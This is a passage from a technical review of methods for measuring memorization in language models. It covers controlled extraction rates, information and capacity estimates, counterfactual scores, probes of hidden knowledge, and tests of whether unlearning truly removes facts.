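If r is 2%, t is 50% and f is 5%, the procedure reports 5.9%, almost three times the true share. A tester who has estimated f from matched controls can subtract it:

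g − f = r × (t − f)

The corrected figure, called the calibrated memorization rate, can't be more than r because t − f can't be more than 1. In the example it is 0.9%, less than half the true 2%. Cooper and colleagues therefore describe it as a lower bound on the total memorization in the model.

The subtraction works only if the controls pass at the same rate as training passages the model has not memorized. Even then, with 5,000 passages and 5,000 controls, the 0.9% estimate has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, so another sample could easily give 0.3% or 1.6%. A careful report therefore includes an interval with the estimate.

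A tester who combines procedures has to run the same combination on the controls. For example, a tester might try 100 prompts on each passage and count the passage as memorized if any prompt produces it. If each prompt independently has a 0.1% chance of producing a given unseen passage, 9.5% of unseen passages will pass. Subtracting only the single-prompt rate of 0.1% would leave almost all of these false positives in the result.

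Morris and colleagues found a case where the correction removes nearly all of the apparent memorization. They trained models on carefully deduplicated web text and tested whether greedy decoding could complete the training sequences. The success rate fell as the training set grew, but it levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for unseen text. Without that comparison, the models would have seemed to have memorized a small share of even the largest training sets.

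### Three quantities called memorization

Even a corrected result can be a lower bound on different things:

- **Recoverable share:** the proportion of training passages that some procedure could get the model to output.
- **Information held:** the number of bits that the model stores about the training text, beyond general knowledge of the language.
- **Effect of training:** how much better the model predicts a passage because that passage was in the training data.

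A few typical cases show how far apart these can be.

| Text | Exact match from its prefix | Information held | Effect of training on one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A software licence that occurs 500 times | Yes | High | Almost none |
| A random identifier that occurs once but that the model can output | Yes | High | Large |
| A news report that occurs once and has a slightly lower loss as a result | No | Low | Small |
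| A counting sequence | Yes | Almost none | Almost none |

Exact-match generation gives a lower bound on the recoverable share if the tester corrects for predictable text like the counting sequence. It estimates the other two quantities poorly. In some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, a simple loss threshold identified members with a score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5, even though the models completed none of the training sequences.

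Loss can measure the information a model holds about a passage or the effect of training on that passage, depending on the comparison. The first requires a reference model that represents general knowledge, and the second requires models trained with and without the passage.

Loss-based choice can also measure either quantity if the true answer is random. A model that always picks the right answer from four equally likely options must hold at least 2 bits about each answer. If an experimenter chooses at random which sentence of a paraphrase pair to insert into the training data, as in Hubble, a consistent preference for the inserted sentences is an effect of training on them.

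### Turning loss into bits

Morris and colleagues measure how much information a model holds by how far its predictions could compress a text with a method called arithmetic coding. The tester doesn't need to compress anything, because the compressed length can be calculated from the loss.

To remove general knowledge, they compare the compressed length under a reference model with the shorter of the lengths under the two models:

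bits held = max(0, log₂ p(trained model) − log₂ p(reference model))

If the reference model predicts the text better, the result is zero rather than a negative number.

Suppose a 200-token passage has an average loss of 3.0 nats per token under a reference model and 1.0 under the trained model. The difference over the whole passage is 2.0 × 200 = 400 nats, and dividing by 0.693 gives about 577 bits. But some of that difference may exist because the reference model is worse at predicting text in general. If the trained model would have had a loss of 1.8 without training on this passage, then 346 of the 577 bits come from its general skill and only 231 from training on the passage.

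| Reference model | Its loss per token | Bits apparently held |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model | 3.0 | 577 |
| An equally capable model that never saw the passage | 1.8 | 231 |
| A stronger model that also trained on the passage | 0.9 | 0 |

The result is a lower bound only if the reference model predicts the passage at least as well as the trained model would have without training on that passage. With a weaker reference, the estimate of memorization can be too high, as it is with an uncorrected match rate. If the reference has itself memorized the passage, the estimate is too low. For real text, Morris and colleagues used either a model of the same size trained on the entire dataset or the model with the lowest loss, so their estimates are more likely to be too low than too high.

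Adding up the bits for separate passages can also underestimate what the model holds about the whole dataset. Suppose two passages each end in a random choice of "yes" or "no", and the model has stored only whether the two endings are the same. It then holds one bit about the pair but none about either ending alone. Morris and colleagues prove that, for independent passages, the sum over passages is at most the information held about the dataset, which is at most the information in the model's weights.

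### How many bits a model can hold

The estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight comes from training on random tokens, where the reference is exact. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so encoding it took 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total. Morris and colleagues trained models with about 100,000 to 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of these sequences. The number of bits a model held rose with the size of the set up to a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity.

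For a model with 6.86 million weights, the plateau was about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Across 16 combinations of width and depth, the measured capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights. Doubling the storage per weight increased the measured capacity by only 9%.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that this is a lower bound, because training may not find the weights that would store the most. They also call it "a clear upper-bound", which can be true only of their particular training procedure. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-weight model on random sequences. Longer training increased the amount it stored, from 3.04 bits per weight after 16,000 steps to 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, each doubling of the training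 time added only 2 to 4%.

Counting negative results as zero also lowers the measured capacity. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, was pretrained on ordinary text, so before further training it needs 1,068 bits to encode one of Tan and colleagues' 704-bit sequences. Training has to save more than 364 bits on a sequence before the measure rises above zero.

Capacity also depends on what the model has to memorize. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to random labels and found about 0.78 bits per weight. An earlier study by Allen-Zhu and Li used synthetic biographies and found about 2 bits per weight when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit at 100 repetitions.

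*How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) argues that limited training and tuning made earlier estimates too low. The researchers searched for the narrowest one-layer model that could memorize a given number of random facts, repeating each fact up to 40,000 times. The required width grew only logarithmically as the number of facts rose from 45 to 49,920. This supports reading the earlier figures as lower bounds, but it doesn't give a higher figure for a whole model, because the analysis excludes the table that holds a vector for every token. In these experiments, that table grows with the number of facts.

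The 3.6 figure can't prove that a model is too small to have memorized a particular book. That would require an upper limit on capacity, and the only certain one here is the storage itself, 16 or 32 bits per weight. An average over the training data doesn't rule out memorizing a single work either. If the estimate holds for a model with 8 billion weights, the model can store about 29 billion bits. Spread evenly over 15 trillion training tokens, that is only 0.002 bits per token, but the 231 bits in the example would take up less than a hundred-millionth of that capacity. The estimate is an extrapolation at that size, since the largest model in the capacity experiments had 20 million weights.

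### Training with and without a passage

For ordinary text, the ideal reference is the same model trained without the passage. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, built a measure on this comparison:

mem(x) = average of M(A(S), x) when S contains x − average of M(A(S), x) when S does not

Here x is a training document, S is a random subset of the training data, and A(S) is the model trained on S. M measures how well the model predicts x. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens in x for which the model's most probable guess is correct, given the true text before each token. If models trained on a document get 80% of its tokens right on average and models trained without it get 45%, the document's score is 0.35.

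Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of a dataset of about 2.1 million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so they could use the same models to score every document. Training a pair of models that differ by a single document wouldn't work well, because every document would need its own pair and the randomness in training would hide the document's effect.

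Even so, the method took a lot of compute. Each model had about 112 million weights and was trained for 60 passes over its quarter of the data. For one dataset, this is equivalent to 6,000 passes over all the documents, and the researchers repeated it for three datasets. Repeating it with the largest current models would take too much compute to be feasible. The score also measures what a training procedure does on average, so it can't show what a particular released model has memorized.

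Unusual documents scored highest. An old press release in capital letters scored 0.65, while two near-identical reports about stock options scored about 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them could not learn them.

Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. Extraction tests show the opposite trend, because repeated text is easier to generate. The score falls because a model trained without one copy has usually been trained on another. If a document has ten near-duplicates, only about 6% of the models trained without it will also have been trained without all ten (0.75¹⁰). The score is therefore a poor measure of how well a model has memorized a widely copied text.

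Removing all the near-duplicates together would give a better estimate for such a text. Hubble's developers did something similar when they deleted web pages that matched their planned insertions. But the tester has to decide where to stop. If the tester also removed every report of the same event, and then every document on the same subject, the test would gradually come to measure general learning instead of memorization.

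Counting correct guesses can also miss an effect of training. If the true token is already the model's first choice, raising its probability from 30% to 90% leaves the score unchanged, even though sampling becomes much more likely to produce the passage.

### When a string starts to be memorized

*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) compares three rules for deciding when a model begins to memorize a string. Under the recollection-based measure, memorization begins when the loss on the string falls below a fixed threshold. The counterfactual measure compares that loss with the loss of a model trained for equally long without the string. Contextual memorization, which the paper proposes, compares it with the lowest loss that the model trained without the string reaches at any point in training.

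Suppose that these are the losses after each pass over the training data:

| Pass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the string | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model trained without it | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The loss without the string falls while the model learns the language, then rises as the model memorizes other strings. Counterfactual memorization begins at pass 2, when the loss with the string (1.0) is below the loss without it (1.1). Contextual memorization begins at pass 4, when the loss with the string first drops below 0.6, the lowest loss reached without it. With a threshold of 0.2, recollection begins only at pass 6.

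The contextual score is the reduction as a share of that lowest loss:

(lowest loss without the string − current loss with it) ÷ lowest loss without the string

At pass 6 this is 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83. The counterfactual score uses the current loss without the string instead, which gives 0.7 ÷ 0.8 = 0.88. Ghosh and colleagues prove that contextual memorization never begins earlier than counterfactual memorization and never has a higher score, because the lowest loss can't be greater than the current one.

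One experiment tracked three strings that occurred with different frequencies while Mistral-7B was trained on an artificial language. By the recollection-based measure, the model began to memorize the most frequent string at pass 6, the next at pass 10 and the least frequent at pass 12. The other two measures gave the reverse order. The most frequent string shared more grammatical patterns with the rest of the data, so a model could predict it fairly well without having seen it, and its loss had to fall further before either of these measures counted it as memorized. The order did not reverse in every case, but the measures also disagreed about when memorization began on text in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali.

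The fixed threshold gave especially odd results in comparisons between languages. At the point where the model predicted unseen strings best, a threshold of 0.2 classified none of the strings in a highly varied language as memorized, but almost all of those in a repetitive one. By the other two measures, the model had memorized nearly all the strings in the varied language and a sizable share of those in the repetitive one.

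The recollection-based measure is still a reasonable choice for a privacy audit, because it needs only the finished model and the text, and because a leaked phone number does the same harm however the model came to produce it. But it also counts common phrases such as "Good morning" as memorized.

The counterfactual measure is the earliest to detect that training on a string has affected the model, an effect someone could use to infer that the string was in the training data. Part of this effect may be faster learning, since the model might later have predicted the string just as well without training on it.

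Contextual memorization is the strictest of the three measures. Ghosh and colleagues compare an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have predicted much of it anyway and so relies less on memory. Accounting for this difference makes the measure well suited to separating memorization from general skill, but it normally requires retraining the model for each string. The researchers avoided most of this retraining by using unseen strings of similar frequency as stand-ins, which worked in their artificial languages but is harder to justify for ordinary text. They do not claim that contextual memorization is better than the counterfactual measure, because the two serve different purposes.

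Ghosh and colleagues also used a substitute that takes less compute on 10,000 strings that an earlier study had classed as memorized by Pythia 1B. OLMo-1B, trained on a different dataset, predicted 38.5% of them at least as accurately as Pythia did. They conclude that these strings are predictable from context. Many are predictable, such as lists of consecutive dates, but their examples also include a Bible passage and a software licence, which both models may have memorized. The share of strings that a model could predict without memorizing them may therefore be lower than 38.5%.

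## Experiments that recover text the standard probes miss

A lower bound doesn't show how much memorized text the test missed. To investigate, researchers change one part of the test and run it again. They accept near copies, ask for a fact in another way, read the model's internal calculations or train the model further. Each change can reveal more memorized text, but it can also make a text easier to produce without memorization, so testers also have to run the changed test on texts that weren't in the training data.

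### Searching for near copies

A model can have zero probability of generating a suffix exactly, even when it usually generates text that differs by only a single space. To count these near matches, Cooper and colleagues measured the total probability of all continuations within five edits of the true 50-token suffix.

Nobody can score all of these continuations one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just two of the 50 tokens. Sampling is also slow, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Cooper and colleagues used a form of beam search instead:

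1. Give the model the prefix, list the 40 most probable next tokens and keep the best 20.
2. Extend each of these 20 partial continuations by its own 40 most probable next tokens. This gives 800 candidates, of which the search again keeps the best 20.
3. Repeat until the candidates are 50 tokens long, and keep all 800 at the last step.
4. Add up the probabilities of the candidates that are within five edits of the true suffix.

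The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. Each candidate's probability is exact, but the search may have dropped some near copies, so the sum is a lower bound.

For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix. Greedy decoding failed the exact-match test because a slightly altered version was more likely, at 14.8%. The exact suffix and the near copies that the search found had a combined probability of at least 71.6%.

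On the 10,000 Wikipedia passages, counting near copies raised the share of suffixes extracted from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. Greedy decoding with exact matching found 0.61%. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on 5,000 passages from articles written after the training data ended. The rate stayed near zero at every edit limit, so the looser match counted little text that the model could predict without having seen it.

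The gain was larger for Llama 2 70B on *The Great Gatsby*. 1,606 passages reached the usual 0.1% cutoff only when near copies counted, and 1,289 of them had an exact generation probability of zero. In one case, near copies had a probability of 77.7% and typically differed from the original in the spacing around a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel. If so, some near copies are exact copies of another edition, and they failed the exact-match test only because the test used the wrong edition.

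### Counting the tokens that need correction

Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measure how close a model comes to an exact match. They give the model the true text before each suffix token and count the suffix tokens that are not its first choice. They call this count k, a fourth meaning for the letter. Greedy decoding reproduces the whole suffix if and only if k is 0. In the passage where Pythia 12B ranked the 37th token second and every other suffix token first, k is 1.

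Chen and Shokri tested 7,000 training passages from seven parts of the Pile, using the last ten tokens of each as the suffix. On Pythia 6.9B, 10.5% of the suffixes needed no corrections (k = 0), and another 18.7% needed one or two. They describe every passage with a k above 0 as partially memorized, which would be 89.5% of the passages.

The measurement does not support a figure that high, because a model also correctly predicts many tokens of text it has never seen. If a model predicted 58% of the tokens in unseen text correctly, a ten-token suffix would need about 4.2 corrections on average without any memorization. The training passages in Chen and Shokri's test needed about 3.9. The 58% is only an assumption, but the example shows why the count needs a baseline from non-members, and Chen and Shokri report the count only for training passages. They find that k is lower for larger models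 and for computer code, but better prediction alone could explain both results.

A low k is much stronger evidence when the suffix is long, because a model that picks the right token 58% of the time would almost never need just one correction in 50 tokens.

Chen and Shokri also tried to recover the suffixes that greedy decoding gets wrong. At each step, their method favors tokens to which the tested model assigns a much higher probability than a far smaller model does. On Pythia 6.9B, it recovered 9.1% of the suffixes that needed one correction and 0.2% of those that needed two. But it failed on about 13% of the suffixes that greedy decoding reproduces. Used alone, it would recover about as many passages as greedy decoding. Combining the two methods would raise the lower bound by less than one percentage point.

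### Changing the order or wording of a question

Standard generation tests follow the order of the training text, and Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that results can depend heavily on that order. They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". They paired the names and descriptions at random, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), so a model could not have learned the connection elsewhere. When the prompt contained the description, the correct name was no more probable than random words.

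This failure affects loss-based choice as well as generation. If the true name is no more probable than the nine other names offered with it, the test result will be near chance, even though the model trained on the sentence. A test that starts from the name could succeed.

Many researchers took the reversal curse for a basic limit of models that predict text from left to right, but later experiments showed that it depends on the training:

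- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model with a different training objective, got about 80% on a reversed task where Llama got 0%.
- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions.
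- *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical when the training data contained both orders.
- Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the data used for fine-tuning and raised a 1-billion-weight model's success rate on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

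When an ordinary model can't answer a reversed question, the evidence suggests that it hasn't stored the reversed fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had learned to answer in both directions and found signs that they stored each direction as a separate entry. A model that fails the reversed question may therefore have no link from the description back to the name, even if it has memorized the sentence. For an audit, this means that testing "Whose number is this?" gives little information about whether the model can answer "What is this person's number?"

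The reversed question also has to be fair. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always produce something that follows from it. For example, "Paris is a city" gives no reason to complete "A city is" with "Paris", so a model that doesn't is not making an error.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on synthetic biographies, each in one fixed wording. The models memorized the text but could not answer questions about the people in it, even after fine-tuning on questions and answers about other people. When the training data contained each biography in several wordings, the models could answer. Recall also depended on the prompt in Hubble, where the model could produce ID numbers from a full biography but not from a name.

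### Reading the model's internal states

A model may also hold information about an answer that its output probabilities do not reflect. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, as it processes text, and researchers can train a small classifier to read information from these numbers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used such a classifier to test whether models encode more facts than they express.

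For each question, they collect correct and incorrect answers and score each one. They then pair each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculate the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. If a score based on hidden states gets a clearly larger share than any score based on output probabilities, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The list contained two correct answers and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

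| Score for an answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Its probability | 3 of 8 |
| Its probability, adjusted for length | 2 of 8 |
| The probability that the model calls it correct when asked | 5 of 8 |
| The classifier's score | 8 of 8 |

The raw and per-token rules of loss-based choice use the first two scores. Here the raw rule would have picked "BMW", which had a probability of 76%, over "Volvo Buses", whose probability was close to zero.

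The full study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the true answer if it was missing. The classifier did better than every output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its share of correctly ranked pairs was on average 40% higher than that of the best output-based score, a relative increase equivalent to going from 50% to 70%. The increase was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

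The best output-based score always came from asking the model whether a proposed answer is correct. A tester who can't read hidden states can therefore recover some of what loss-based multiple choice misses.

Repeated sampling would have almost entirely missed the facts tested by 7.2% of the questions. For these questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong and the true answer had a generation probability below 1%, yet the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer.

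#### Whether the classifier could know the answers

An added classifier could learn facts itself, and the test would then measure the classifier's knowledge instead of the model's. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 separate questions and removed overlaps with the test. For example, if a training question asked whom a person had married, that person could not be the answer to a test question, which kept the classifier from learning the test marriages. The classifier was also linear, meaning it only computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state.

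The wrong answers in the classifier's training data came from the model itself, because a classifier trained on absurd wrong answers might learn only to reject improbable answers. The training questions were also limited to ones the model could answer. Otherwise, the classifier might have learned to recognize which questions the model knows, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question.

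These precautions make it unlikely that the classifier supplied specific facts, but it could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like. "Volvo Buses" repeats a word from the question, and favoring such answers would help with questions about manufacturers in general. A good control would train the same kind of classifier on a model that had never seen the tested facts. If that classifier ranked the answers almost as well, most of the apparent hidden knowledge would be a general ability to recognize plausible answers. The study makes no such comparison with facts known to be absent from training, so the 40% gap is not a calibrated estimate of memorization.

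### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Developers often use the standard probes to check whether a model has unlearned something. A high loss on a text, or chance-level accuracy on questions about it, is weak evidence that the information is gone, because many unlearning methods train the model to do badly on these measures. Gradient ascent, for example, changes the weights to raise the loss on the unwanted text, so the loss may be high afterwards only because the model has learned to suppress the text.

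Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter definition of removing information. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed information about that year only if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, if the true year had been 1949. By this definition, accuracy far below chance is a sign that unlearning failed, because a model needs information about the right answer to avoid it consistently.

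One test for removal used sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After a whole set was unlearned, the model was retrained on four fifths of the facts and tested on the rest. If unlearning had only taught the model not to give this kind of answer, retraining might undo that habit without showing the model any of the facts it was tested on.

On Llama 3 8B, three unlearning methods lowered accuracy on facts from the original training data, one less than the others. After the further training, accuracy on the held-back facts returned to at least 88% of the level the original model reached after the same training. This applies to unlearning that lowered accuracy on other questions by at most 5%.

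The ratio somewhat overstates the recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model gets 60% on four-option questions, a recovery of 88% means an accuracy of 52.8%. After subtracting the 25% expected by chance from both accuracies, the recovery is 79%, which is still most of the original model's above-chance accuracy.

#### Facts that researchers know are still there

In one experiment, Deeb and Roger made sure the information stayed in the weights. They taught a model random birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of questions correctly. They then applied unlearning to only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, even though the first half was unchanged. Training on some of the birth years brought accuracy back to 83%.

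Someone who saw only the 35% accuracy would probably have concluded that unlearning had removed nearly all the information. This is the clearest demonstration that low multiple-choice accuracy doesn't prove information is gone, although the researchers hid the information deliberately, and real unlearning may work differently.

In the ordinary tests on random birthdays, by contrast, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. The model had learned the birthdays through fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger suspect makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. If so, researchers who plant facts by fine-tuning and then remove them will overestimate how well unlearning works on the original training data.

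Failing to recover facts doesn't prove that they were removed, either. Deeb and Roger note that if an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some of the facts might not bring back the others.

#### Recovery with a different prompt or other training text

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that simply rewording the prompt, or adding a few examples to it, could raise accuracy on unlearning tests more than tenfold. Accuracy can rise that much only if it starts below 10%, and guessing gets 25% on four-option questions, so on such a test part of the increase may be a return to guessing. They also found that further training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance, which a return to guessing would not explain.

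*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing only the prompt and using greedy decoding recovered about twice as much as random sampling. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), questions that require several connected facts often recovered more than direct questions. Recovery through these multi-fact questions matters for safety, but it is weaker evidence that the model still stores the deleted fact, because the model might have inferred the answer from facts that nobody tried to remove.

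Studies disagree about which texts restore forgotten information when a model is trained further. *BLUR* (2025), an unlearning benchmark, tested three methods and found that training on barely relevant text made the model's answers more like its original ones, though closely related text had a larger effect. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that sentence structure matters more than topic. In its tests, training on text about the same people in a different format did not restore the forgotten information.

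*BLUR* uses ROUGE-L, which also rises when a damaged model starts writing normal sentences again, so a higher score does not necessarily mean the model has recovered knowledge.

### Controls for answers supplied by the tester

One objection to all of these methods is that a tester can make a model output text it never memorized, given a strong enough prompt or enough training. This is plainly true of prompts, since a model can repeat text that the prompt contains. According to Cooper and colleagues, the 2020 study that extracted text from GPT-2 excluded such prompts by rule because it found no simple change to its definition that solved the problem.

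Requiring the prompt to be shorter than the text does not solve the problem either. A prompt of 22 tokens, chosen freely from a vocabulary of 32,000, can carry up to 330 bits of information. Encoding 23 tokens of an unseen sentence takes only about 100 bits if the loss is 3 nats per token. The shorter prompt can therefore carry more than enough information to specify the sentence, which helps explain how a computer search could find a prompt for a remark made after the model's training ended.

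Matched controls address this without a rule about which prompts to allow, as long as the tester puts as much effort into finding prompts for the non-members. A prompt the tester writes before seeing the answer is less of a concern, although it can still narrow the range of plausible answers.

The equivalent control for further training is a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger trained such a model on some of the random birthdays and tested it on the others. Its accuracy never exceeded 31.2%, so the training taught it very little about the held-back birthdays. Training is therefore unlikely to have supplied the answers in the experiment where accuracy rose from 35% to 83%.

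The control is less direct for historical dates and other facts from the original training data, because there is no copy of Llama 3 that learned everything except those facts. The argument here depends on the facts being independent of each other. Training on the year of one event might teach a model to guess plausible years for others, but it can't teach the model which year is correct.

*UNO* (2025) used a more complete control, though on image generators. It gave unlearned models and a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted images the same brief training to bring those images back. On a dataset of faces, every unlearned model then produced more of the unwanted images than the retrained model did, so some information had remained. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer. Checking only whether the unwanted images returned would not have distinguished these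 two cases.

The same comparison gives a better target for loss. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) compared a small translation model after unlearning with one that had never seen the removed text. The paper's measure is zero if, on average, both models rank the text equally against unseen text. Suppose a model that never saw a passage has a loss of 2.5 on it. A loss of 2.5 after unlearning would be consistent with removal, but a loss of 9 would show that the model still processes the passage differently from unseen text.

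A model can retain traces of unwanted text after unlearning, even when its loss on that text matches that of a model retrained without it. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends comparing the two models' hidden states as well as their outputs. Testers can retrain small models for this comparison, but retraining a large one takes the computation that unlearning is meant to save. With a large model, they can instead add invented facts by fine-tuning, test unlearning on those facts, and use the copy saved before fine-tuning as the control. However, facts added this way may be easier to remove than those from the original training data.
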